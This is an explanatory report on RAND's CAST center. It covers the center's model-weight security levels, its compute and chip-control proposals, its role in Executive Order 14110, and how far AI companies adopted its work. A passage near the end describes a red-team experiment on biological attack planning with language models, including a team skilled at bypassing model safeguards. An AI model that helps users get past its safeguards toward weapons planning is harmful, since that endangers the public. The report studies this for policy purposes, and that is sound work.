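# The track record and influence of the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST)

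## What is RAND CAST, and how can its influence be judged?

The RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST) is a research center inside the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit that studies public policy. RAND grew out of a research project for the US Army Air Forces in the 1940s, and US government agencies still commission much of its work. CAST studies what advanced AI and biotechnology mean for national security. Its researchers write mainly for the companies that build the most capable AI models and for the governments that oversee those companies or may do so in the future.

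### Two centers become one

RAND created CAST on 1 October 2025 by merging its Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) with its Meselson Center. RAND's newsletter announcing the merger described TASP as studying how "dual-use" technologies, which can serve both good and harmful ends, change global competition and threats. The Meselson Center had worked on reducing risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. Those descriptions overlap a good deal, but a RAND job advertisement, *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, divides the work more simply, with AI policy at TASP and AI security and biosecurity at Meselson. It also puts the merged center's size at about 75 full-time staff, less than three years after the two centers started.

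Jeff Alstott was TASP's founding director. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI, lists earlier posts at the White House and at IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Sella Nevo, who directs the merged center, CAST, came to RAND from Google, where he led a team that used machine learning for humanitarian problems such as flood forecasting. He was already running the Meselson Center when SecurityWeek interviewed him in June 2024.

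RAND lists eight research areas for CAST. Four concern AI directly: the security of AI systems, the computing power behind them, their energy demand, and the overlap between AI and biology. Two more are society's resilience to a catastrophic outbreak and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger all ordinary life. The last two are technology policy and building AI analysts that could do the center's research faster than people can. CAST also runs Canary, a joint project with the AI evaluation group METR that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, especially in biology.

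CAST is only one of the RAND centers that work on AI. It belongs to a division named Global and Emerging Risks, and when RAND (2026) announced a new head for that division in March, it listed CAST and the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI as separate centers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Joel Predd directs the AGI center, according to RAND's list of the division's leaders, which also includes heads for a China center and a forecasting initiative. CAST draws on researchers from all over RAND, so the centers are not fully separate. Still, if a government acts on a paper from Predd's center, that alone does not show that CAST has influence.

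### Weights, compute and uplift

Most of the debate about CAST's influence concerns its work on AI security, computing power and biological weapons.

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, when a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts the numbers to improve its output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the best-known report from CAST's predecessors, explains why a thief would want them. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost, by one estimate, less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. A thief would therefore avoid almost all the expense, and could use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to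 SL5, by the strongest attacker each should stop.

Compute means the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Policymakers are interested in it because chips are physical objects, so governments can count, tax or stop them at a border far more easily than ideas or files.

Uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from an AI model, compared with the internet and other existing tools. A chatbot's alarming answer about a dangerous germ provides little uplift if the same facts are on a public health agency's website. RAND (2024) tested for uplift in planning biological attacks. Teams of researchers played attackers and wrote plans, some using a language model and the internet and others using only the internet, and experts scored the plans. With the models available in summer 2023, RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups'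 scores.

### Which center produced which report

RAND attributes *Securing AI Model Weights* to the Meselson Center in the preface, which gives a Meselson address for inquiries. The report could be mistaken for a TASP product because Alstott, TASP's director, co-wrote it, but Nevo is the first author. The Meselson Center also produced a sequel, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), on how governments might get AI companies to adopt protections for model weights.

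The biological study is harder to attribute. Its preface names no center, and a library catalog record lists both the Global and Emerging Risks division and the Acquisition and Technology Policy Program, which belongs to another part of RAND. In the acknowledgments, however, the authors thank Alstott, as head of TASP, for overseeing the portfolio that contained their research, and the leaders of the acquisition program for reviews and quality control. TASP thus has a good claim to the study, though perhaps not to all of it. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a second paper on the subject, came out on 31 December 2025, three months after the merger, but the AI models that Brent and McKelvey questioned were from 2024.

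Gabriel Kulp was the lead author of the main early paper on compute, which proposed controls built into AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same subject, lists Kulp as a Technology and Security Policy (TASP) Fellow at RAND, so the earlier work probably came from TASP. The later paper is not a RAND publication, and a note in it says that Kulp's views there are personal.

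Reports published since the merger are easier to attribute to CAST. RAND credits the center with *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for heavily protected buildings in which to run AI models, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five security levels to a different target for theft, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better.

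CAST inherited both of its predecessors, TASP and Meselson, so crediting one's work to the other does not change CAST's total. The total does change if CAST's work is confused with that of the rest of RAND, and outsiders often credit only "RAND".

### What the center claims

CAST's director has made a large claim for it. In an interview on RAND's own website, RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo said in July 2026 that the center had been "pivotal in recent years" to US policy, to the security of AI laboratories and to informing governments around the world. CAST was then less than ten months old, so the claim has to cover TASP and the Meselson Center as well. In its introduction to the interview, RAND added that Nevo's work on model weights "set a standard for security now used in many frontier AI labs". ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models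 and their makers.)

These are a director's words in an institute's own publicity, and the interview mentions no law, agency or company that changed because of CAST. The claim may still be true, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere, and each part needs different evidence. A center can inform a government simply by giving a briefing that officials attend. Being pivotal to policy is a much stronger claim, because it implies that the policy would have been different without the center.

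Another reason to ask for outside evidence is that much of CAST's research has no client who commissioned it. A study commissioned by a ministry has at least one reader with a reason to use it. According to RAND, the center starts much of its work on its own initiative with money from donors, so it must find users for that work afterward.

### Degrees of adoption

"Influence" can mean anything from a footnote to a locked door, so it helps to separate five degrees of adoption.

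Citation is the weakest evidence of influence. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has a footnote citing a RAND paper on the electricity that AI data centers will need. The footnote shows that someone at the agency found the paper useful as a source, but it doesn't show what any government then did.

A piece of research is more influential when outsiders use it as a benchmark, as when a company measures its own defenses against RAND's security levels. The report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues builds directly on the levels for model weights, but Nevo co-wrote both that report and the one that defined the levels, so it isn't an example of outside adoption.

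The next sign of influence is a public promise. Several AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. If a company's framework says it will reach SL3 before releasing a model with a certain level of capability, the public can hold the company to that promise, though the company can later change it.

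A legal requirement is harder to avoid. Mitch and colleagues describe a possible one for AI security, in which Congress passes a law, a new institute in the Department of Commerce sets standards for developers of high-risk models, and companies that fall short face rising penalties and eventually a suspension of operations. This is one of four options they offer, and it remains an illustration.

The last degree is practice, meaning the safeguard exists and works. For the data center design, that would be a finished building that resists trained intruders. Mitch and colleagues treat checking compliance as separate from the rules themselves, and their proposed checks include audits, in-person inspections and break-in tests by government experts. They studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Gaps in adoption were more frequent where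 a regime had weak rules, checks, penalties or leadership.

Each degree of influence is better evidence than a citation alone, but one degree does not always require or lead to another. For example, a company may install a protection it read about in a RAND report without ever mentioning the report, and a legislature may pass a rule that nobody enforces.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Much of CAST's advice is private. Another RAND job advertisement, for a *Research Lead*, describes leading the center's dealings with the White House, regulatory agencies and other national governments, and organizing briefings and policy roundtables. Few of these meetings leave a public record. AI companies also have reason not to describe their defenses in detail, since doing so would help attackers. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that such organizations hold information they cannot responsibly share. As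 a result, practice, the strongest degree of adoption, is the one outsiders can observe least often.

Some advice can be traced, such as *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues, 2025), a March 2025 response to a public request for ideas on the US government's AI action plan. Anyone can compare its proposals with the finished plan, but a match would only suggest influence, because other respondents may have asked for the same things.

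RAND's influence on AI chip controls is hard to separate from that of other institutes. The blogger struct (2024) compared RAND's paper on the subject with one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and found that they proposed similar solutions. CNAS (2024) was still arguing for such mechanisms that December. If a government adopted them, each institute could reasonably cite its own paper as an influence, though the officials involved might have read both papers or neither.

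Ideas also spread through people who move between institutes and government. Jason Matheny led White House policy on technology and national security before he became RAND's president in July 2022, and had earlier founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's short biography, *Jason Matheny*. Alstott also worked on technology at the White House, and in April 2025 he held a post at the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, alongside his job at RAND. Because of contacts like these, officials will listen to a center when they would not listen to an outsider. The contacts also make the direction of influence harder to judge, because an idea that appears first in a RAND report and then in a policy may have started in a government office.

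*Securing AI Model Weights* used interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, as a primary source for its recommendations. When one of those companies later follows a recommendation, it may be taking RAND's advice or doing what its own security team already favored. In the second case, the report could still matter by giving that team a respected document to show executives, but this is a more modest influence than changing anyone's mind.

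The hardest part of judging CAST's influence is working out what would have happened anyway. AI companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their weights, as RAND noted. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in September and December 2023, before the final report on model weights appeared, though an interim version also dates from 2023. So we can't credit the final report with companies' wish to protect their weights or their practice of making public safety promises.

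Some evidence holds up better against this objection. A company that uses a label such as "SL3" in RAND's sense has plainly taken it from RAND, whereas one that merely encrypts its files could have got the idea from any security textbook. An adopter's own statement that a report changed its plans would be better still. The difficulty of the measure also matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the lower levels of their scale for protecting know-how are close to good industry practice, which most leading developers may already follow. The top two levels call for isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel, and may need help from the state. A company that took those steps would be going well beyond ordinary commercial caution, which would make it easier to believe that RAND had influenced the decision.

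## How far have its security levels been adopted?

Anthropic and Google both name RAND's security levels in their frontier safety frameworks. SL4 is the level that should stop most operations by state hackers, and neither company has made a promise to reach it that holds regardless of what its competitors do. Most other AI companies with such frameworks describe their security without naming a RAND level.

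### What each level should withstand

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024, sorts attackers into five classes by the skill and resources behind a single operation. It then lists 38 "attack vectors", or routes by which someone might steal a model's weights, including through buildings, suppliers and staff as well as computer networks. RAND listed a route if there was evidence that attackers had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public.

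Experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. Each defense was then assigned to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks. Eight of the 38 routes were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

| Level | What a system should withstand | Some of what the level adds |
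|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, terrorist organizations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
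| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on data output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection equal to that for top secret material, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system can likely do so.

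RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". Developers have to offer commercial models to customers over the internet, and RAND did not believe that ready-made products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A developer aiming for SL5 would need equipment that did not yet exist, including security hardware designed for machine learning, and probably help from national security agencies. However, RAND was describing several years of engineering, and it left out measures that would need novel research.

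RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over the details of SL3, and disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. Some insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to its weights to a few tens, which others considered unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. A company that promises SL4 is therefore relying on RAND's synthesis of conflicting expert opinions. RAND acknowledged this, and wrote that its lists of measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

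When RAND published its security levels, companies had already released safety frameworks. RAND thought these frameworks still lacked concrete plans for security, and it offered its levels as a rough blueprint.

### Anthropic and SL4

Anthropic has its own scale of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. For more dangerous future models, the policy referred to an "ASL-4 security standard". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, equates that standard with RAND's SL4. It adds that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards, and that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar ones.

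Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released on 24 February 2026, separated what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. SL4 was placed among the industry recommendations and remained there in version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July. That version recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" both when AI could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons and when AI could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first case, Anthropic's own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards to more uses. In the second, its plan for preventing theft centers on "moonshot" research projects.

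Anthropic has retained a conditional version of the promise. If it has such a research-automating model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument, along the lines of the industry recommendations, that the risk is contained. If all its competitors can already make such arguments, it will match or exceed their protection. Wording such as "roughly" and "along the lines of" gives Anthropic a lot of discretion, but SL4 still constrains it somewhat in these cases.

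Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post that cited RAND. The company argued that it could not meet the highest security requirements alone, and as an illustration it quoted RAND's statement that SL5 was "currently not possible". The quotation is accurate, but the level that Anthropic had moved was SL4. RAND warned that SL4 would cost much more in productivity and convenience than the levels below it, but did not call it impossible. The word "currently" was also 21 months old by then. RAND had urged companies to start on the slow parts early, and Anthropic used the report to explain why it could not promise the result. This is real influence, though probably not the kind RAND wanted. (Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, was among the people RAND had thanked for help with its report.)

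Williams and Freund judge that Anthropic weakened its future security commitments without lowering any existing protection. On balance they prefer an honest policy to promises a company won't keep, but they note that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or investment instead. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched the moonshot research projects (Anthropic 2026), which is some evidence of effort but doesn't yet protect any weights.

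Anthropic's current security looks closer to RAND's SL3. The ASL-3 safeguards it activated in May 2025 were meant to stop attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and the company's own employees, which is nearly RAND's list for SL3. In October 2024, five months after RAND's report, Anthropic said it was planning controls that also overlap heavily with RAND's. They include approval by more than one person for access to weights, research tools that give no direct access to them, decoys to detect intruders, an insider-threat program and regular sweeps of the premises. The overlap may reflect RAND's influence, but Anthropic did not credit RAND in that plan, and many of RAND's experts understood that organizations outside AI already used many of the measures in the report.

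A company that meets ASL-3 has also not necessarily met SL3. Insider threats are central to SL3, but in the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard covers. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that users who bypassed the safeguards were more likely to cause this than an employee who stole the model.

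### Google and the other developers

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. Its security levels set goals "in line with the corresponding level in the RAND model weight security framework". Google concedes that RAND did not design its scale for the risks of automated AI research, but uses it for them as "the most useful reference in this area". This is some of the best evidence of influence in any company's framework, because Google explains in its own words why it chose RAND's work.

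Google, however, adopted only RAND's security goals and principles, not the concrete measures listed under each level. It says so in a footnote, quoting RAND's own disclaimer in support. Google therefore agrees with RAND about which attackers a "level 3" system should stop, but decides for itself what to build.

For models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, Google recommends "Security Level 2+". Google created this level by adding measures to SL2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It considers SL3 unnecessary for the weapons risk because the people who would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be skilled at stealing one. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI progress and SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of its AI researchers, but says SL4 "must be taken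 on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

Google's previous version had the same condition. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, quotes it in the same words, so Google had made SL4 a collective task before Anthropic did. Google had also previously recommended level 2 where it now recommends 2+, so it raised a RAND-based target less than two months after another company stepped back from one.

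Google's levels are still recommendations. The company can accept weaker security if it matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the higher standard but finds that the framework still depends on Google's internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

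Among the other developers in METR's comparison, the coding company Magic credits RAND most explicitly. It promises security measures based on the recommendations in RAND's report if its models become proficient at certain dangerous tasks, but it doesn't commit to a numbered security level.

None of the security passages that METR quotes from OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and NVIDIA mentions a RAND level. OpenAI lists types of practice, such as access management and auditing. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". xAI states that it already has enough security to prevent theft by a motivated attacker outside government, which sounds like a claim to be near SL3. Microsoft requires high-risk models to be protected against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is very close to RAND's definition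 of SL3. Microsoft may have borrowed from that definition, or both may have used the ordinary vocabulary of security teams, so the similarity is weak evidence of RAND's influence.

Similar labels can also be misleading. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, has its own four numbered "security levels". Its level 2 is meant to make theft by a state-sponsored group highly unlikely, a goal that RAND reserves for SL4 and above.

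### What the law requires

A RAND level came closest to entering European regulation during the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts led for the European Commission. The Code gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with their obligations under the AI Act. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, based first on the Code's third draft and later mainly on its final text. The version based on the third draft required security that met at least RAND's SL3 goals.

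The final Code's security commitment, as METR quotes it, asks for "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" that keeps the risks from theft and unauthorized access acceptable. It names no RAND level and leaves the details to the measures under it. RAND's work could still matter indirectly, because signatories also recognize in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, and a company or regulator could use RAND's levels to argue what that means.

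California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe in it how they secure unreleased model weights. The clause on weights sets no minimum security level, but a company that wrote "SL3" into its SB 53 framework would be legally required to meet that otherwise voluntary level. Anthropic's references to SL4 probably don't have this effect, since the company handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document.

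### Can anyone check?

Neither Anthropic in its policy nor Google in its framework claims to have reached a particular RAND level, and outsiders would find such a claim difficult to verify. RAND acknowledged that judging whether a real system meets a level is challenging and even controversial, because systems differ and experts disagree. Google adopted the goals without the measures, which makes verification harder because an auditor would have no agreed list to check.

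A fixed list of recommendations can go out of date, and RAND expected its AI-specific ones to change rapidly. A company could also follow every item and still neglect a weakness specific to its own systems. RAND therefore presented the lists as a calibration tool. A company that does something slightly different may be just as safe, but one that consistently falls short of the SL3 list probably isn't at SL3.

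Break-in tests would be better evidence than labels or lists, and RAND's levels include them. SL3 calls for testing by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. SL4 adds deliberate attempts to extract the weights. Such tests could support a claim to SL3 fairly well, but they would be weaker evidence for SL5, because the most capable states may have methods that no tester knows. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

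Anthropic has promised a roughly annual third-party review, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its defenses work. The company's regular risk reports must also discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations and, where relevant, whether it believes it meets the matching standards. Readers could therefore learn whether Anthropic thinks it has reached something like SL4. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of those reports only in narrow circumstances, such as when a report covers an exceptionally capable model and the public version omits important information.

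The other main objection, made by Google, is that strong security slows innovation, and that one company's sacrifice does little for society if thieves can take an equally capable model from a competitor. This argument is serious when several companies are level with each other, but much weaker for a company with a clear lead, because thieves have no equivalent to steal elsewhere. Anthropic accepts this in its conditional promise. RAND also suggested that companies could avoid part of the slowdown by letting researchers use the weights through restricted tools instead of denying most of them access.

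### Protecting know-how and buildings

CAST has since extended the levels from weights to know-how, or "algorithmic insights", which can be as valuable to a rival as a finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. But an insight may be simple enough to explain in a conversation. Their paper lists 44 ways insights can leak, and its expert participants rated those that depend on people, including careless conversation, as highly feasible for even the weakest attackers.

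Their main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing up information so that few people know all of it. The divisions become stricter from the second of the five insight levels to the fifth. A company must also protect the underlying weights, but it can choose a different level for them, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. They describe what each level would require but do not tell companies which to choose. They warn that security is likely to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because restrictions on know-how affect everyday conversation and collaboration.

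The report came out only in July 2026, and it recommends some measures that companies were already planning. In October 2024, Anthropic announced plans to restrict employees' access to training techniques by role and to divide sensitive assets into compartments. CAST can't take credit for that decision, although its more detailed levels might help a company decide how strict to make such controls.

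The other obstacle to adopting the highest levels is the data centers themselves. RAND wrote that SL4 may require changes to how companies set up data centers, and that SL5 means rethinking how they build them. Google lists "enhanced data center security" among the measures that its level 4 may include, but the phrase is too general to trace to CAST's design, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*. A building specification or construction contract that cited the design would be much better evidence of adoption.

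## Did its work on biological risk and compute change policy?

RAND researchers helped the White House write part of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. This is the clearest case of CAST's predecessors influencing a government, although President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. RAND published most of its research on AI and biological weapons after the order. The results of its January 2024 experiment did not support what a RAND witness had told the Senate.

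### Six proposals and an executive order

Jeff Alstott, TASP's director, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. In his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), he proposed six actions, four on AI and two on gene synthesis, which is making genetic material to order. Biden signed the executive order six weeks later, and Section 4 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) covers many of the same topics.

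| Alstott's proposal | Section 4 of the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who runs very large jobs | Owners report location and total computing power; planned cloud checks cover foreign customers only | Partly adopted |
| Developers of powerful models keep them secure during and after training | Developers describe their protections to the government, with no minimum standard | Partly adopted |
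| Independent assessors review powerful models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of safety tests; nobody gains the power to delay a model | Partly adopted at most |
| A safe harbor lets companies and agencies share safety problems | No such provision | Absent |
| Gene synthesis providers and equipment makers check their customers | A federal framework includes customer screening; federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it | Partly adopted |
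| Providers screen orders above a set length for dangerous sequences | The same framework and funding condition cover screening, with no set length | Partly adopted |

The order captured none of the six proposals in full, although Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, claimed in a September 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that it captured all of them.

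The order left out the main element of the third proposal. Alstott wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, with risk assessments before training, tests during it and a safety review before release. If a model failed, the government could have stopped its development and release until the developer fixed the problem. The order only required developers to send the government their test results, including any on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons. Section 4 gave officials no power to stop a model's release, even if the results showed it was dangerous.

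Section 4 does not include the safe harbor Alstott proposed, a protected setting in which companies and agencies could tell each other about safety problems as they found them. The closest provision created an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, whose tasks included advice on responding to incidents, but such advice does not protect a company that admits a fault.

The numerical thresholds are better evidence for Cruz's case. Alstott suggested that security rules could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, several times more than any earlier system had used, and the order adopted the same figure as its interim threshold for reporting. For clusters, Alstott had suggested a threshold of 10,000 advanced chips, but the order set a looser one of 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of the time, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so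 a cluster of 10,000 would have reached only about a tenth of the limit.

### How much of the order came from RAND?

Accounts of RAND's role differ. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped with the drafting, while a RAND spokesperson later said only that it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter also cites a Politico report that Alstott and other RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on section 4. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarizes the Politico report in similar terms. Cruz, who also objected to RAND's funders, had reason to exaggerate its role, while the spokesperson had reason to downplay it. But even by the spokesperson's account, RAND advised the people who wrote the order.

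Many of the ideas were already circulating. In March 2023, Matheny had asked senators, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, to consider requirements for tracking where AI hardware goes and what people use it for, which RAND can count as its own earlier work. However, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing record, *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows that before Alstott spoke, Senator Mitt Romney described both chip tracking and pre-release expert trials as suggestions already under discussion. RAND probably had more influence on the order's wording and thresholds than on the decision to regulate testing and computing power at all.

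### What survived, and what came back in 2026

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Later that month, he ordered officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

California's SB 53 still uses the figure of 10^26 to define a frontier model, so the number helps determine which companies must publish a safety framework. California may well have taken it from Biden's order, in which case RAND's influence was indirect.

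Federal testing of AI models also continued. The Trump administration renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by May 2026 CAISI had announced partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some models before release. *Trump’s AI policies sound oh so familiar* (Nusca, 2026) described the administration as close to reviving many Biden-era policies. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Trump dropped a planned order later in May after lobbying by people including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

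Trump signed an order after all on 2 June, asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Participation is voluntary, and the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

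This is closer to Alstott's third proposal than Biden's order was in that people outside the company examine the model before the public can use it, but further away in that the company can refuse. Officials have sometimes gone beyond the voluntary arrangement. The biosecurity blogger mattsbiodefense (2026) wrote in *Five Things* that the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models on 12 June, ten days after the order, and that Anthropic restored one of them, Fable 5, on 1 July. The blogger complained that enforceable decisions were being made case by case. Alstott had proposed a regular review process, so such decisions hardly follow RAND's testimony.

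Crediting RAND with the 2026 policy would be a stretch. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, compared the planned reviews to drug approval, and Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes cybersecurity as central to the order. By then, AI's hacking abilities had given the government its own reason to want early access to frontier models.

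### Cloud customers, chips and the diffusion rule

Alstott wanted data center operators to check the identity of anyone running a computation large enough to train a powerful model. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to propose narrower rules. American cloud providers would have to report foreign customers, but not American ones, who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. They would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers verified customers' identities. The order built these rules on Executive Order 13984, a January 2021 measure against foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. RAND's testimony argued for applying customer checks to AI training, but RAND did not invent such checks for the cloud.

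RAND's paper on chip-based controls went further by putting the restriction inside the hardware. Under one of its designs, a chip would stop working at full capacity unless its owner kept renewing a license. Another would limit which chips could work together, so that a buyer could not combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A government would not have to rely on customs officers or a buyer's promises, but an owner with physical possession of a chip can try to defeat the lock. RAND's claim to originality is modest here too, because CNAS proposed similar mechanisms. Before Alstott testified at the September 2023 hearing, Senator Maggie Hassan had already said that Congress should eventually require all AI hardware to run only "fundamentally safe systems".

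The Biden administration's last major step on compute was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. It would have sorted countries into tiers, with few limits on chip exports to close allies and caps for most others, and extended export controls to the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. RAND published an analysis after the government issued the rule, so the analysis could help officials and companies understand the policy but can't have shaped its text. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before most companies had to comply.

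### Did the models of 2023 help attackers?

The case for controlling AI models rested partly on biological risk. Alstott told senators that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". The written testimony cites no study for this claim.

RAND's own experiment on planning biological attacks used models available shortly before the hearing. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, formed 12 main teams of three and divided them among four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, another had the internet and the language model "LLM A", and the third had the internet and "LLM B". The experimenters assigned teams at random. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours.

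Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, met for two days to hear the reasons behind the highest and lowest scores, and scored again. The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores, which penalizes a plan that is strong in one area and very weak in the other.

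Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a language model averaged 3.30. The difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap at least that large. Teams using LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams using LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. None of the 12 plans scored in the satisfactory range of the experts' scale.

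The experiment compared eight plans with four, too few to rule out a useful amount of help from a language model. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a language model to about 0.8 points better. For LLM A alone, the upper end is close to two points better. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made much the same objection and added that RAND had not named the models, which makes it hard to know where else the result applies. Walsh also thought RAND overstated its conclusion by saying that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since the experiment tested only planning.

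The models' refusals also make the result harder to interpret. LLM A would not answer many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it said they went back to ordinary searches as a result. For those teams, the study measured the effect of the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge. RAND added a team skilled at getting around safeguards, and it earned the highest score, 5.24. But the researchers attributed its success to careful reading of academic literature. Fewer experts also judged its plan, and they did so without the formal discussion that had lowered other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Differences between teams seemed to matter more than access to a model.

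Alstott's testimony and the experiment do not strictly contradict each other, because a model can "assist" an attacker without providing any uplift. But Alstott also warned that more advanced models would bring "ever-greater reductions" in the barriers to an attack, which implies that existing models had already lowered them. A senator would naturally have understood the claim that way, and RAND's best evidence from the period neither supported nor disproved it.

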